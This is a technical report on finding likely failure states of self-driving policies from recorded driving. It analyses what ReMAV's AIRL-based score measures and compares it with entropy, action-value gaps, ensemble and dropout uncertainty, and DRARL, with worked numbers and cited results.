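# Finding where a driving policy is likely to fail from its recorded driving, without training an adversary

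## Why failures are hard to find, and what recorded driving offers

A driving policy is the program that maps a self-driving vehicle's observations to steering, throttle and brake commands. Much of its safety testing consists of looking for situations in which the vehicle crashes or leaves the road. With a mature policy, this happens so rarely that most test drives, on the road or in a simulator, end without incident, and engineers learn little from them. They therefore try to concentrate testing where trouble is likely. One way is to build an adversary, a second program that runs the policy repeatedly and learns what makes it fail. Another is to score each moment of driving that has already been recorded and run the resource-intensive tests only on the moments that look risky.

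### The parts of a driving test

Several times a second, a driving policy receives an observation and outputs an action, such as "brake gently" when the car approaches a pedestrian crossing where someone is waiting at the kerb. The situation at one such instant is a state. *ReMAV* (Sharif and Marijan, 2023), a framework for testing from recorded driving, uses the camera image itself as the state. The image is 168 by 168 pixels in three colours, and the policy uses it to pick one of nine discrete commands. An image doesn't capture the whole situation, since it can't show, for example, a child hidden behind a parked van.

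A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions, written τ = (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂), …, (s_T, a_T). A ten-second approach recorded at ten steps per second contains a hundred such pairs.

Someone who has only these pairs has black-box access, meaning they can see the inputs and outputs but not the computation between them. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) uses the term more broadly, for any system whose internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. By that definition, a large neural network is a black box even to the company that owns it. Mathematicians can prove properties of small networks from their weights, but the proofs do not scale to millions of parameters.

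Most tests of the policy take place in closed-loop simulation, where its actions change what happens next. If the simulated car brakes late, it reaches the crossing sooner and the next image shows the pedestrian closer. In replay of a fixed recording, the next frame is the same whether the policy outputs "brake" or "accelerate".

### Failure as a yes-or-no outcome

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give a definition that fits most of this field. The tester chooses a starting situation x, for instance the car's speed and the pedestrian's position. The run also depends on a random part Z, which the tester neither controls nor observes: sensor noise, or a pedestrian who hesitates. The outcome c(x, Z) is 1 if the run ends in failure and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is the expected value of that outcome,

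p = E[c(X, Z)],

where X follows the distribution of situations that the policy meets. In plain words, p is the average of all the ones and zeros, with common situations counting for more than rare ones.

The failure probability p depends heavily on the weighting. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, state the weighting explicitly as an "operational scenario distribution". Suppose a policy fails on 1 approach in 1,000 at night and on 1 in 100,000 by day. If a tenth of its driving is at night, p is about 1 in 9,200. If half is, p for the same policy is about 1 in 2,000. A failure probability therefore means little without a statement of where and when the car drives.

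Studies also differ in which events count as failures. Sharif and Marijan count collisions with vehicles, pedestrians and objects, as well as departures from the road. In their driving experiments, Uesato and colleagues count only collisions with a wall. Under either definition, a yes-or-no outcome discards information about how close the car came to failing. A car that misses a pedestrian by ten centimetres scores 0, the same as one that stops ten metres short.

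### What random testing costs

Let ε be the probability that a run fails. If the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all pass is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−εn) for small ε. The first failure takes 1/ε runs on average, and the chance of seeing no failures in that many runs is about 37%.

If a policy completes n runs without a failure, the tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, any failure rate that would produce such a record less than one time in twenty. Setting (1 − ε)ⁿ = 0.05, where ε is the failure rate per run, gives an upper limit of about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

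Suppose the car at the crossing fails on 1 approach in 10,000. A tester who simulates 1,000 random approaches has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, and could then claim only that the failure rate is below 0.3%, thirty times the true rate. Supporting the claim "below 1 in 10,000" takes 30,000 runs without a failure. The policy would have to fail much less often than 1 in 10,000 to be likely to pass that test, because even one that fails once in 20,000 approaches has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs.

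Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) faced roughly this problem with a commercial trucking planner in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They simulated a car cutting in ahead of the truck and added random errors to the truck's estimate of that car's position. In 2,000 episodes, which took 26 hours, the truck never collided. By the 3/n rule, this puts an upper limit of 0.15% on the collision rate, but only for that manoeuvre and that model of sensor error. At the same 47 seconds per episode, a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about 55 days of simulation for each expected collision. The team also tested a textbook driver model at random, and it failed 40.1% of the time. Random testing therefore works well on a bad policy but becomes less effective as the policy improves.

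Random testing can also leave an engineer unable to choose between candidates. Uesato and colleagues tried to rank 50 versions of a controller for a simulated humanoid that must stay upright. In random tests, 36 of the 50 never fell, so the results gave no way to rank those 36.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the zero-failure formula to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing at 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet has a fatality rate no higher than this would take 275 million miles without a fatality, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fleet's rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

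Google's test fleet had then covered about 1.3 million miles. In September, Waymo (2026) put its total at 270 million, so the mileage in the old calculation now looks feasible. But the formula assumes a constant failure rate, and Zhao and colleagues point out that software updates and changing surroundings can break that assumption. Even this much driving contains very few examples of the accident at the crossing, and they are a limited basis for studying how the policy fails. Waymo counts 76 fewer pedestrian-injury crashes than its benchmark for human drivers predicts, a reduction of 93%, which implies that only about six took place. Quartz (2026) reported the same percentage for over 220 million miles.

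*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes two obstacles besides rarity. The space of situations is high-dimensional, and a policy may fail in several unrelated ways. The car at the crossing might miss a pedestrian against a low sun and might also misjudge one who turns back halfway, and finding the first fault would not reveal the second.

### Three ways to spend a test budget

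Random testing draws situations in proportion to how often the car meets them. Although it takes many tests, it gives an unbiased estimate of p and needs no theory about where the failures are. It also tends to find the common faults first. Zhao and colleagues describe a study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would appear about once in 5,000 years of normal operation. A search that finds only such bugs can produce an impressive list and leave the product hardly any safer.

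An active adversary runs the policy, observes how close each run came to failure, and uses the result to choose the next disturbance. Corso and colleagues describe miss distance, the closest approach between two road users, as a common guide for the search. This method can find failures where random testing finds none. After 1,000 training episodes each, both adversaries that Warner and colleagues tried produced truck collisions within 300 further episodes. But the search requires many runs of the policy, and *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that methods built to find individual failures tend to converge on a single one and leave the rest of the space unexplored.

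Pre-filtering from recorded driving narrows the search before any resource-intensive test begins. It beats random testing if it meets a condition that Zhao and colleagues derive for directed testing in general. If the policy fails in one set of situations, called the failure region, let q be the probability that a random test hits that region and d the probability that a directed test does. If engineers repair whatever they find, the expected failure probability after t tests is q(1 − q)ᵗ with random testing and q(1 − d)ᵗ with directed testing. Directed testing therefore leaves a lower expected failure probability if and only if d is greater than q.

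Pre-filtering therefore helps only if failures are more common among the selected states than in driving overall. If the selection covers 2% of approaches to the crossing but contains half of all the failures, a tester meets a failure once in 400 runs instead of once in 10,000. The targeted tests miss the other half, which lies outside the selection. If the score instead selects approaches where failures are rarer than average, testers find failures less often than they would without it.

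The procedure has four steps:

1. **Record.** Collect trajectories, here many approaches to the crossing, with the state and the action at each step.
2. **Score.** Compute a number for every state. It may be a confidence score, which should fall where the policy's behaviour is unsettled or the conditions are unfamiliar, or it may be an estimate of the chance of failure.
3. **Set a threshold.** Choose the value beyond which a state goes forward to testing. States beyond it are flagged states, perhaps the half-second in which the pedestrian leans forward and the car has not yet slowed.
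4. **Test the flagged states.** Run the policy from those states, or disturb its sensor input or the other road users there, and see whether a failure follows.

The saving comes from scoring, which takes less compute than testing. A score usually takes one pass through a neural network. Uesato and colleagues found that even in simulators that need relatively little compute, running the environment takes far more compute than training and querying their predictor.

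### What "offline" can mean

All of this work is called offline because the scoring step uses existing data and involves no new interaction with the policy. The term covers several quite different kinds of data.

The most direct kind of recorded driving is a log of the policy under test. Sharif and Marijan, for example, run their finished policy through ordinary simulated episodes, store the state-action pairs, and use them to learn a model of the policy's typical behaviour. Someone still has to run the policy to get such a log. The data are offline only in the sense that no adversary was involved in the recording and that developers often already have these logs from routine testing.

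Logs of earlier versions are also attractive because they contain failures. Uesato and colleagues reuse records from the policy's own training, when it still crashed often, and assume that the early versions fail in ways related to how the final one fails. That assumption is harder to defend for logs from a different planner. The textbook driver model in the trucking study would quickly produce many collisions, but nobody has shown that they resemble the commercial planner's rare collisions.

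Human driving is the most plentiful source, but it is also the furthest removed from the policy being tested. *Fusing Driver Perceived and Physical Risk for Safety Critical Scenario Screening* (2026) treats extracting hazardous scenarios from natural driving data as a key step in testing. Such data can show that a crossing is dangerous for people, but they cannot show where this particular policy is weak because they contain none of its actions. Rarity is still a problem too. The same paper cites work at Waymo in which 11 rare scenarios, including flocks of birds crossing the road, made up 0.03% of the data from 6.4 million logged miles. More driving helps only slowly because, as *Dash2Sim* (2026) notes, each extra fleet hour yields mostly common scenarios.

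Any of these logs may come from a simulator or from the road, and the source matters as much as whose driving is recorded. A simulated log gives exact positions and records every collision unambiguously, but it covers only the kinds of event the simulator can produce. A road log contains real sensor noise and pedestrians but very few crashes, partly because test vehicles have mostly carried trained operators who take over when a failure looks imminent. As Kalra and Paddock describe, developers then have to work out what the vehicle would have done without the intervention.

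A state flagged in recorded driving is only a suspected failure. For example, the log may show that a car slowed a little late at a crossing while a pedestrian stayed on the kerb. It can't show whether the car would have hit her if she had stepped out. Most methods, including those that use recordings to pre-filter states, need to run the policy in a closed-loop simulator to find out.

The answer then depends on how accurate the simulator is. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which 3.4% of road scenarios and 2.25% of simulated ones end in a near miss. They require 95% confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, but the simulator reaches only 83%. Underestimating risk in this way is more dangerous than overestimating it, which wastes an engineer's time on crashes that could never happen on the road. When the simulator fails to reproduce a real hazard,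 a correctly flagged state looks safe.

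## Scoring states by how typical they are of the policy

Sharif and Marijan's ReMAV framework records and scores driving, the first two steps of pre-filtering, using a technique from imitation learning. In a simulator, a second program learns to copy the recorded driving. A classifier learns to tell the copy from the original, and its output becomes a score for each state-action pair. Sharif and Marijan interpret a low score as a sign of uncertainty in the policy. Their formula supports a weaker reading, in which a low score marks driving more typical of the copy than of the policy.

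The framework appeared as a preprint in 2023 and in the *IEEE Open Journal of Intelligent Transportation Systems* in 2024. Both abstracts give the same main failure figures. The setup described below comes from the preprint.

### The recorded driving

The policy under test is a neural network that learned to drive by reinforcement learning, or trial and error guided by a numerical reward. It trained for 1,002,016 steps in CARLA, an open-source simulator for driving research presented in *CARLA* (2017). The reward rose with distance covered and speed. Colliding with a vehicle or object subtracted 100 points, while leaving the road subtracted half a point. The policy therefore had a strong incentive to avoid collisions but a very weak incentive to stay on the road.

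Sharif and Marijan then recorded the finished policy in three scenarios from one of CARLA's towns: a straight road with no other traffic, a pedestrian crossing, and a three-way intersection with other cars. They ran 50 episodes of up to 2,000 steps in each scenario. This produced at most 300,000 state-action pairs and took about four hours.

Each camera image contains 84,672 numbers. VGG-16, a standard image-recognition network, reduces them to 12,800 features. That count matches the network's last pooling layer, which outputs a 5-by-5 grid with 512 features per cell for an image of this size. The score uses no other information from the image. Because the grid is coarse, a distant pedestrian who fills only a few pixels may hardly change the features.

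The scoring method uses nothing else from the recordings. Black-box access is enough, and the method doesn't need failure labels or knowledge of the policy's training reward.

### Learning the score through imitation

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning produces behaviour from a given reward. ReMAV adapts a version called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), from *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017). It uses the recordings and two neural networks, an imitator that drives and a discriminator that classifies. Training repeats a cycle of four steps.

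1. The imitator drives in the simulator, badly at first.
2. The discriminator receives state-action pairs from the recordings and from the imitator. For each pair it outputs a number D between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the recordings. Training adjusts the network to minimise −E[log D] over the recorded pairs plus −E[log(1 − D)] over the imitator's pairs, which pushes D up on the former and down on the latter.
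3. A formula turns D into a reward, R(s, a) = log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)).
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the imitator so that it earns more of this reward. The imitator's driving moves closer to the recordings, and the discriminator's job gets harder.

*Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference* (2026) uses the same cycle to estimate rewards for a different kind of controller.

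Suppose the pair is "pedestrian waiting at the kerb, brake gently". If the discriminator outputs D = 0.9, the score is log 0.9 − log 0.1, or about 2.2 with natural logarithms. At D = 0.5 the two terms cancel and the score is 0. At D = 0.02 the score is about −3.9. The formula also spreads out cases with nearly equal values of D. For example, D = 0.01 gives about −4.6, and D = 0.0001 gives about −9.2.

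After 500 training episodes, Sharif and Marijan use only the discriminator. They run the policy under test for another 60 episodes, 20 per scenario, and compute R for each state-action pair. The distribution of these scores represents the policy's normal behaviour, and they derive a threshold for each scenario from it.

The word "adversarial" in AIRL refers to the contest between imitator and discriminator, and nothing attacks the car at this stage. Simula's *Aizaz Sharif defended his thesis* describes two systems from Sharif's doctoral work. The earlier one, MAD-ARL, trains adversarial driving agents to expose failures in an autonomous car, whereas ReMAV starts by modelling the car's own behaviour.

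The term "reward" can also mislead. AIRL normally assumes that the recorded driver is an expert, so driving that earns a high reward is also good driving. Sharif and Marijan drop that assumption and call their policy a non-expert, so the learned reward doesn't measure driving quality. If the policy habitually clips the kerb on a right turn, doing so can earn a high reward.

Fu and colleagues found a related limit in a maze experiment. They learned rewards from an agent that had to go round a wall on the left, then moved the opening to the right and trained new agents on those rewards. When the rewards depended on both state and action, the new agents took the old path, which was now blocked. Only AIRL with a reward that depended on the state alone got them to the goal consistently. ReMAV scores state-action pairs, so its reward model is of the first type and measures how closely driving resembles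 past behaviour. This is fine for describing a policy, but it is a reason not to treat the score as a measure of the policy's objective or of how well it is doing.

### What the score measures

Sharif and Marijan do not derive what their score measures. The analysis below is this report's inference from their formula and the standard theory of discriminators.

Take a single state-action pair. Let A be how often it occurs in the policy's driving and B how often it occurs in the imitator's. If the discriminator trains on equal numbers of pairs from each, this pair contributes

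A log D + B log(1 − D)

to the quantity that training maximises. The slope with respect to D is A/D − B/(1 − D). It equals zero when D = A/(A + B), which is therefore the best possible output. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) gives the same derivation for generative adversarial networks, the models from which AIRL takes its contest. Putting this D into the reward formula gives

R = log[A/(A + B)] − log[B/(A + B)] = log(A/B).

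An ideal score is thus the logarithm of a ratio of frequencies. At D = 0.9, the policy produces the pair nine times as often as the imitator does. At 0.5 they produce it equally often, and at 0.02 the imitator produces it 49 times as often. (If the training batches are unequal, every score shifts by the same constant and the ranking stays as it was.)

The ratio splits into two parts:

log(A/B) = log(policy's share of time in s / imitator's share of time in s) + log(π(a|s) / π_G(a|s)),

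where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and π_G(a|s) is the same for the imitator. Only the second part concerns the decision. If the policy brakes gently at the crossing 90% of the time and the imitator 45%, the second part is log 2, about 0.7. The first part concerns how often each of them gets into that situation at all. *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the role of visits explicit: AIRL's training reduces a divergence between the distributions of states and actions that the imitator and the recorded driver visit.

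The first part can outweigh the second. If an imitator never learns to pull away, it might spend all 2,000 steps of an episode in the first few metres, where the policy spends only 20. Every action there then starts with a penalty of log(20/2,000), about −4.6, even if the policy pulls away flawlessly each time.

A low score therefore means "unlike this policy, compared with this imitator". That differs from "unsure", and it also differs from "about to fail". Three invented cases at the crossing show the differences:

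| Situation | Policy's probability of the action | Imitator's probability | Decision part of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy wavers between braking and coasting, and the imitator has learned the same split | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| The policy accelerates towards a pedestrian in dark clothing | 99% | 20% | 1.6 |
| The policy coasts for a moment while the pedestrian is still far away | 1% | 30% | −3.4 |

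The first case is real indecision, but it gets an unremarkable score. The second is a confident and possibly fatal mistake with a high score, so a filter for low scores misses it. The filter flags only the third case, which is harmless.

ReMAV's own results give some reason to take this seriously. Before any disturbance, the policy's rate of leaving the road, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.21 in the pedestrian scenario, 0.19 at the three-way intersection and zero on the straight road. Yet the pedestrian scenario has a positive average score, which Sharif and Marijan take as a sign of good driving, and the straight road has the lowest threshold of the three, −12.05. One possible explanation is that the penalty for leaving the road in training was only half a point, so the policy may do it regularly, and regular behaviour counts as typical. Collisions fit Sharif and Marijan's interpretation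 better, since the three-way intersection, which they identify as the least confident scenario, also had the most collisions. With only three scenarios, neither pattern is strong evidence.

The score can still be useful. A policy's unusual actions probably come more often from situations it seldom met in training, where it has had less practice. If so, low-scoring states contain more failures than average, which is all that pre-filtering requires. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be tested for each policy.

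### The better the imitator, the flatter the score

Suppose the imitator produces every state-action pair exactly as often as the policy does. Then A = B everywhere, the best output is D = 1/2, and the score is zero for every pair, whether it comes from a routine stretch of road or the moment before a crash. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) proves the general result that the contest reaches its optimum only when the imitator's distribution equals that of the data.

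So the variation in ReMAV's scores comes from the imitator's remaining mistakes. Sharif and Marijan's imitator is small, with 20 units in each of its first two layers, and probably makes many of them. Using a larger imitator with the same policy and recordings could change the distribution of scores and which states are flagged, even though the policy's safety would be the same.

Fu and colleagues knew of this problem. They describe the discriminator of an earlier imitation method as unsuitable for a reward because at its optimum it outputs 0.5 for all states and actions. Their remedy was to give the discriminator a particular structure,

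D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / [exp f(s, a) + π_G(a|s)],

in which f is a learned function and π_G(a|s) is the imitator's known probability of the action. With this structure, log D − log(1 − D) equals f − log π_G(a|s). The whole expression still goes to zero under perfect imitation, but f does not. It ends up equal to log π(a|s), the log-probability that the policy itself gives to the action.

That quantity is much closer to confidence. If the policy chose "brake gently" with probability 0.9, f is about −0.1, and if it chose uniformly at random among nine commands, f is about −2.2. The discriminator Sharif and Marijan describe is an ordinary network whose last layer outputs a probability, with no separate f. They use the full difference log D − log(1 − D) as their score.

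A simple repair, in principle, is to add the imitator's log-probability, log π_G(a|s), to ReMAV's score, which cancels the imitator's part of the decision term. This leaves the policy's log-probability and a term for how often the policy and the imitator each visit the state. The second term shrinks as the imitator improves, so a better imitator would make the score more informative instead of flattening it. The repair works only if the recordings preserve the randomness in the policy's choices. If the policy always executes its top-ranked command, each recorded action has probability 1 given its state, so its log-probability is 0 no matter how close the second-ranked command was.

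Even the repaired score would miss the driver who accelerates towards the pedestrian with 99% probability. A policy can be sure and wrong.

### How far a real discriminator is from the ideal one

The log-ratio reading assumes an ideal discriminator. In practice, the true distributions are unknown, and a network trained on finitely many examples only approximates the ideal, as *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) points out. ReMAV's thresholds allow a rough check of how good the approximation is.

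Under an ideal discriminator, a pair that scores below −12.05 is at least e^12.05, or about 171,000, times as common in the imitator's driving as in the policy's. Together, such pairs make up at most 100% of the imitator's driving, so they make up at most one in 171,000 of the policy's pairs. Even if they all fell in the straight-road scenario, which supplies a third of the recordings, a state below the threshold should appear there no more than once in 57,000 steps, or less than once in 28 full-length episodes.

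In ReMAV's tests on the straight road, the score first fell below the threshold after about two seconds on average, before anything had disturbed the car. A score that low means the discriminator put the odds at more than 171,000 to one against the driving having come from the policy, even though the policy drives this way all the time. Those odds are far too extreme for unequal batches to explain, so the discriminator must have been badly overconfident.

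The paper doesn't investigate the cause, but its settings suggest one. The imitator's replay buffer size is 128. If that counts state-action pairs, as the setting's name suggests, the discriminator at any moment compared recordings from three scenarios with a very short stretch of the imitator's recent driving. From that comparison, a network can learn a crude rule, such as "images from the start of the straight road come from the imitator", and apply it with near certainty. The first two seconds of a good run would then look highly suspicious.

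This kind of overconfidence makes the scores less reliable as literal values than as a ranking of states, which could still be useful. A score of −12 on ReMAV's scale is not evidence that the policy almost never behaves this way, let alone that it was extremely unsure.

The score is also unreliable in unfamiliar situations. *Generative Adversarial Networks* notes in its proof that the discriminator need not be defined where neither source produces data. Suppose it snows at the crossing, and neither the recordings nor the imitator's driving contains any snow. Then A and B are both zero, the ratio is undefined, and the network's output may be low or high depending on incidental details of its training. A confidence score should fall in unfamiliar conditions, but nothing in this network's training makes its output do so.

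### The simulation behind an "offline" score

The imitator can't learn from the offline recordings alone. It also has to drive in closed-loop simulation, where it observes the results of its commands and collects rewards. The step counts in the table assume every episode runs to its full length.

| Stage | What drives | Episodes | Steps at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | Policy under test | 150 | 300,000 |
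| Training the reward model | Imitator | 500 | 1,000,000 |
| Measuring normal scores | Policy under test | 60 | 120,000 |

Training the reward model accounts for about 70% of these steps. It can take almost exactly as much simulated driving as training the policy, which took 1,002,016 steps. This is typical of the technique. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), which introduced the earlier method that Fu and colleagues criticise, reports that the method needs few recordings but about as much interaction with the environment as training the expert from scratch.

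The abstract of the 2024 journal version says that ReMAV identifies weaknesses "without the need for active interaction". This is true in a narrow sense, because these stages involve no adversary and the policy doesn't run while the imitator trains. Developers who already have suitable logs can skip the recording stage. They could also score those logs instead of running 60 new episodes, although a discriminator tends to overrate how typical its training examples are. They still have to run the imitator's 500 episodes, so "partly offline" is a fairer description.

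The need for a simulator also limits which logs are usable. In ReMAV, the recorded images and the imitator's images both come from CARLA. If the recordings came from a real car, the discriminator could separate the two sets just by telling photographs from computer graphics. D would then be close to 1 on all real driving, safe or unsafe, and the score would reflect the quality of the graphics. Someone with road logs would need a simulator whose images the discriminator can't tell from real ones, or features that hide the difference.

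*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* proposes starting the imitator from behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict the recorded action from the recorded state, without simulation. This should shorten the training considerably. It would also give ReMAV a closer copy of the policy sooner, which is a drawback with the unrepaired score because that score has less to measure when the copy is closer.

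## Other signs of low confidence in recorded driving

Other scores don't use ReMAV's imitator. They use the policy's own action probabilities, its estimates of the reward each action will bring, how much the outputs of several models differ, or how often something occurs in the data. Most need more than a log of states and actions.

### Entropy of the action probabilities

A policy that chooses among nine commands usually computes a probability for each before it picks one. Entropy measures how evenly it spreads those probabilities:

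H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s).

The entropy H ranges from 0, when one command has all the probability, to log 9, about 2.2, when all nine are equally likely. A policy at the pedestrian crossing that gives "brake gently" 90% and splits the rest evenly among the other eight has an entropy of about 0.53.

An ordinary log contains the executed command but not the probabilities the policy assigned to the possible commands. The tester needs a copy of the policy that outputs these probabilities, and can run it on the recorded states without a simulator.

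The usefulness of entropy depends on how the policy was trained. Ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one action everywhere, even on an empty road, and entropy then can't be used to rank states. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, therefore trained their policies with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which adds a bonus of α·H(s) to the reward at every step. Such a policy acts randomly wherever doing so reduces its reward only slightly, so high entropy often means only that the choice of action hardly matters. The policy may also get the bonus through quirks of the simulator. For example, if the simulator clips all extreme steering commands to the same limit, the policy can vary its output without changing what the car does.

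### The gap between action values

Many reinforcement learning methods also learn an action value, Q(s, a). This is the total future reward, with later rewards discounted, that the car can expect if it takes action a in state s and then continues with its policy. The gap between the best and worst action is

G(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a).

A small gap means that the policy has little reason to prefer any action, which a tester might read as low confidence.

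Huang and colleagues subtract the average value, not the worst, from the best. On most roads at least one command is disastrous, so best-minus-worst can be large nearly everywhere. Suppose eight of the nine commands are worth 10 points and the ninth, swerving into a wall, is worth −90. Best-minus-worst is 100, although almost any command will do, while best-minus-average is about 11. If instead one command is worth 10 and the other eight are worth −90, best-minus-worst is still 100, but best-minus-average rises to about 89.

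This score requires a value function, which a policy trained purely by imitation doesn't have. The value function is also learned from the same experience as the policy, so if training included few pedestrians in dark clothing, the value estimates for that situation may be as wrong as the policy's action.

### Disagreement between models

High entropy can mean that a policy has learned that several actions are equally good, or that it has learned very little about the situation. Comparing several models helps distinguish these cases. Models trained on slightly different data should agree where examples are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce. Such disagreement indicates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data.

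In *Mining the Long Tail*, Guillen-Perez (2025) trained five models to imitate human drivers, each on a different 80% of the data. The disagreement score for a state is the variance of the models' predicted accelerations plus the variance of their predicted turn rates.

Monte Carlo dropout is a less expensive substitute. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training. If it stays on afterwards, repeated passes over the same state give different answers, much as separate models would. Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, used five passes and added two quantities: the standard deviation of the five estimates of the state's value, and

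I(s) = H(average of the action distributions) − average of their entropies.

If two passes over the approach to the crossing both give braking and coasting 50% each, the entropy of the averaged distribution and the average entropy of the passes are both 0.69, so I is 0. If one pass instead gives braking 99% and the other gives coasting 99%, the averaged distribution is still 50–50, with entropy 0.69, but each pass has an entropy of only 0.06, so I is about 0.64. The averaged distribution has the same entropy in both cases, so the subtraction is needed to detect that the passes disagree.

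Monte Carlo dropout requires access to the network's internals and, usually, a policy trained with dropout. Training with dropout can make the policy worse. In Marvi and colleagues' experiments, adding it to the baseline policy lowered the share of agents that reached their goal without a collision from 99.29% to 98.50%. A tester who has only logs can train an ensemble of imitators on them, but the disagreement among them measures how hard the recorded driving is to predict, not how uncertain the policy was.

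Ensembles also fail when all their members make the same mistake. Five models that have never seen a pedestrian in dark clothing may all predict "accelerate" when they encounter one.

### Rare actions and rare situations

The score with the lightest requirements needs only recorded actions. Guillen-Perez divides acceleration and turn rate into a fine grid, counts how often human drivers used each cell, and scores an action by its smoothed inverse frequency. In its simplest form this is

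r(a) = 1 / (f(a) + c),

where f(a) is the share of recorded actions in the same cell and c is a small constant that keeps nearly empty cells from dominating.

This score does not depend on the scene. An emergency stop gets a high score even if it was the right response, and driving straight on gets a low score even with a pedestrian ahead. Measuring how rare a situation is instead requires a model of what normally happens in it.

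Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DRARL*, built such a model to explain disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the automated system. They treat the cause of a disengagement as behaviour by another road user that the policy has seldom met. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a trajectory predictor on the policy's replay buffer, the store of experience from its training.
2. For each road user in the recording, draw 1,000 predictions of where that person or vehicle will be one second later.
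3. Fit a smooth probability distribution to the predictions and look up the actual position. If its probability is below 0.01%, the state counts as out of distribution.
4. Trace back from the disengagement to find where such behaviour began. If there is none, classify the disengagement as casual and leave it out of retraining.

In one case, the predictor forecast that a pedestrian would yield to the car, but she sped up. The method marked the cause as starting when she accelerated, before the driver took over.

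Zhou and colleagues checked how often the method raises false alarms. It correctly found no cause in 92.5% of 2,400 frames of normal driving, and in 94.7% of 600 frames in which the simulated driver had stopped for rubbish on the road, a problem they attribute to perception. At two frames per second, the 7.5% error rate on normal driving would mean a false alarm about every seven seconds. Ignoring road users more than 20 metres away cut the errors from 179 frames to 7. These percentages don't measure how many real policy failures the method finds, and the paper gives only worked examples of those. Also, 1,000 samples contain little direct information about events with a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the amount of smoothing largely determines which positions fall below the cut-off.

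The gains from retraining are indirect evidence that the method finds useful moments. Zhou and colleagues rebuilt 200 real disengagements in CARLA and retrained the policy on fewer than 5% of them. In their simulations, other road users followed the recording until the identified cause began. After that, they could react to the car.

| Retraining method | Pedestrian or cyclist rushes across: collisions / passed | Vehicle cuts in: collisions / passed |
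|---|---|---|
| Direct replay of the recording | 45% / 55% | 42% / 58% |
| Cause placed at a random moment | 12% / 49% | 35% / 50% |
| Cause placed by DRARL | 0% / 82% | 6% / 81% |

The middle row matters most because it differs from DRARL only in when the cause begins. In the first set of cases, the car got stuck 39% of the time with random moments and 18% of the time with DRARL.

DRARL can only be used by people who have access to the replay buffer, and its definition of a cause makes it miss some failures. For example, if the policy fails to brake for a pedestrian who crosses exactly as thousands did in training, DRARL would classify the driver's intervention as casual and discard a genuine failure, because nobody behaved unusually.

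### Using the scores to choose training data

Guillen-Perez compared disagreement, rarity and hand-written danger rules as ways to weight driving logs for offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy without letting it drive. Weighting makes rare situations in the logs appear more often in training. The danger rules combined abrupt manoeuvres, converging paths, closeness to the road edge, distance from the lane centre and the number of nearby road users.

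Every policy learned from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with over 100,000 recorded scenarios, and then drove 1,000 held-out scenarios in closed-loop simulation. These are the collision rates:

| Weighting of the training data | Weights on single moments | Weights on whole scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | – |
| None, with an added imitation objective | 14.0% | – |
| Hand-written rules | 8.0% | 11.5% |
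| Ensemble disagreement | 5.5% | 8.5% |
| Action rarity | 6.5% | 9.0% |

Guillen-Perez emphasises the fall from 16.0% to 5.5%, but the weighted policies also trained with an imitation objective at first, so 14.0% looks like the fairer baseline. Weighting by disagreement led to only ten fewer collisions in 1,000 scenarios than weighting by rarity. If the two sets of results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 1.1 percentage points, slightly more than the difference.

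The experiment shows that these scores find useful training examples, but not that a policy is likely to fail in the states they select, because the collision rates were measured on new policies trained on the reweighted data. Action rarity, which ignores the scene, did almost as well as disagreement. This suggests that much of the benefit may come simply from training on a smaller share of straight, steady driving.

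### Do uncertain states contain more failures?

Recent direct tests have produced conflicting results. Marvi and colleagues sorted about 113,000 simulated drives into ten equal groups by dropout uncertainty. The share of drives that collided, left the road or failed to finish rose steadily from 1.01% in the least uncertain group to 14.96% in the most uncertain.

This result strongly supports pre-filtering. Adding the policy's separate failure rates gives an overall rate of about 3.6%, so the most uncertain tenth contained roughly 40% of all failures. A tester who sampled only from that tenth would find a failure about once in 7 drives instead of once in 28.

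Marvi and colleagues also converted uncertainty into a predicted failure probability, which they call well calibrated because it differed from the observed rate by 1.4 percentage points on average. But the overall failure rate was 3.6%, so predicting 3.6% for every drive would also give a very small calibration error. The rise across the ten groups is better evidence. However, the groups consist of whole drives, and a drive that ends in a crash includes the seconds just before it, when uncertainty may rise too late to be useful. The policy had also trained alongside agents rewarded for making it uncertain, so other policies may not show the same pattern.

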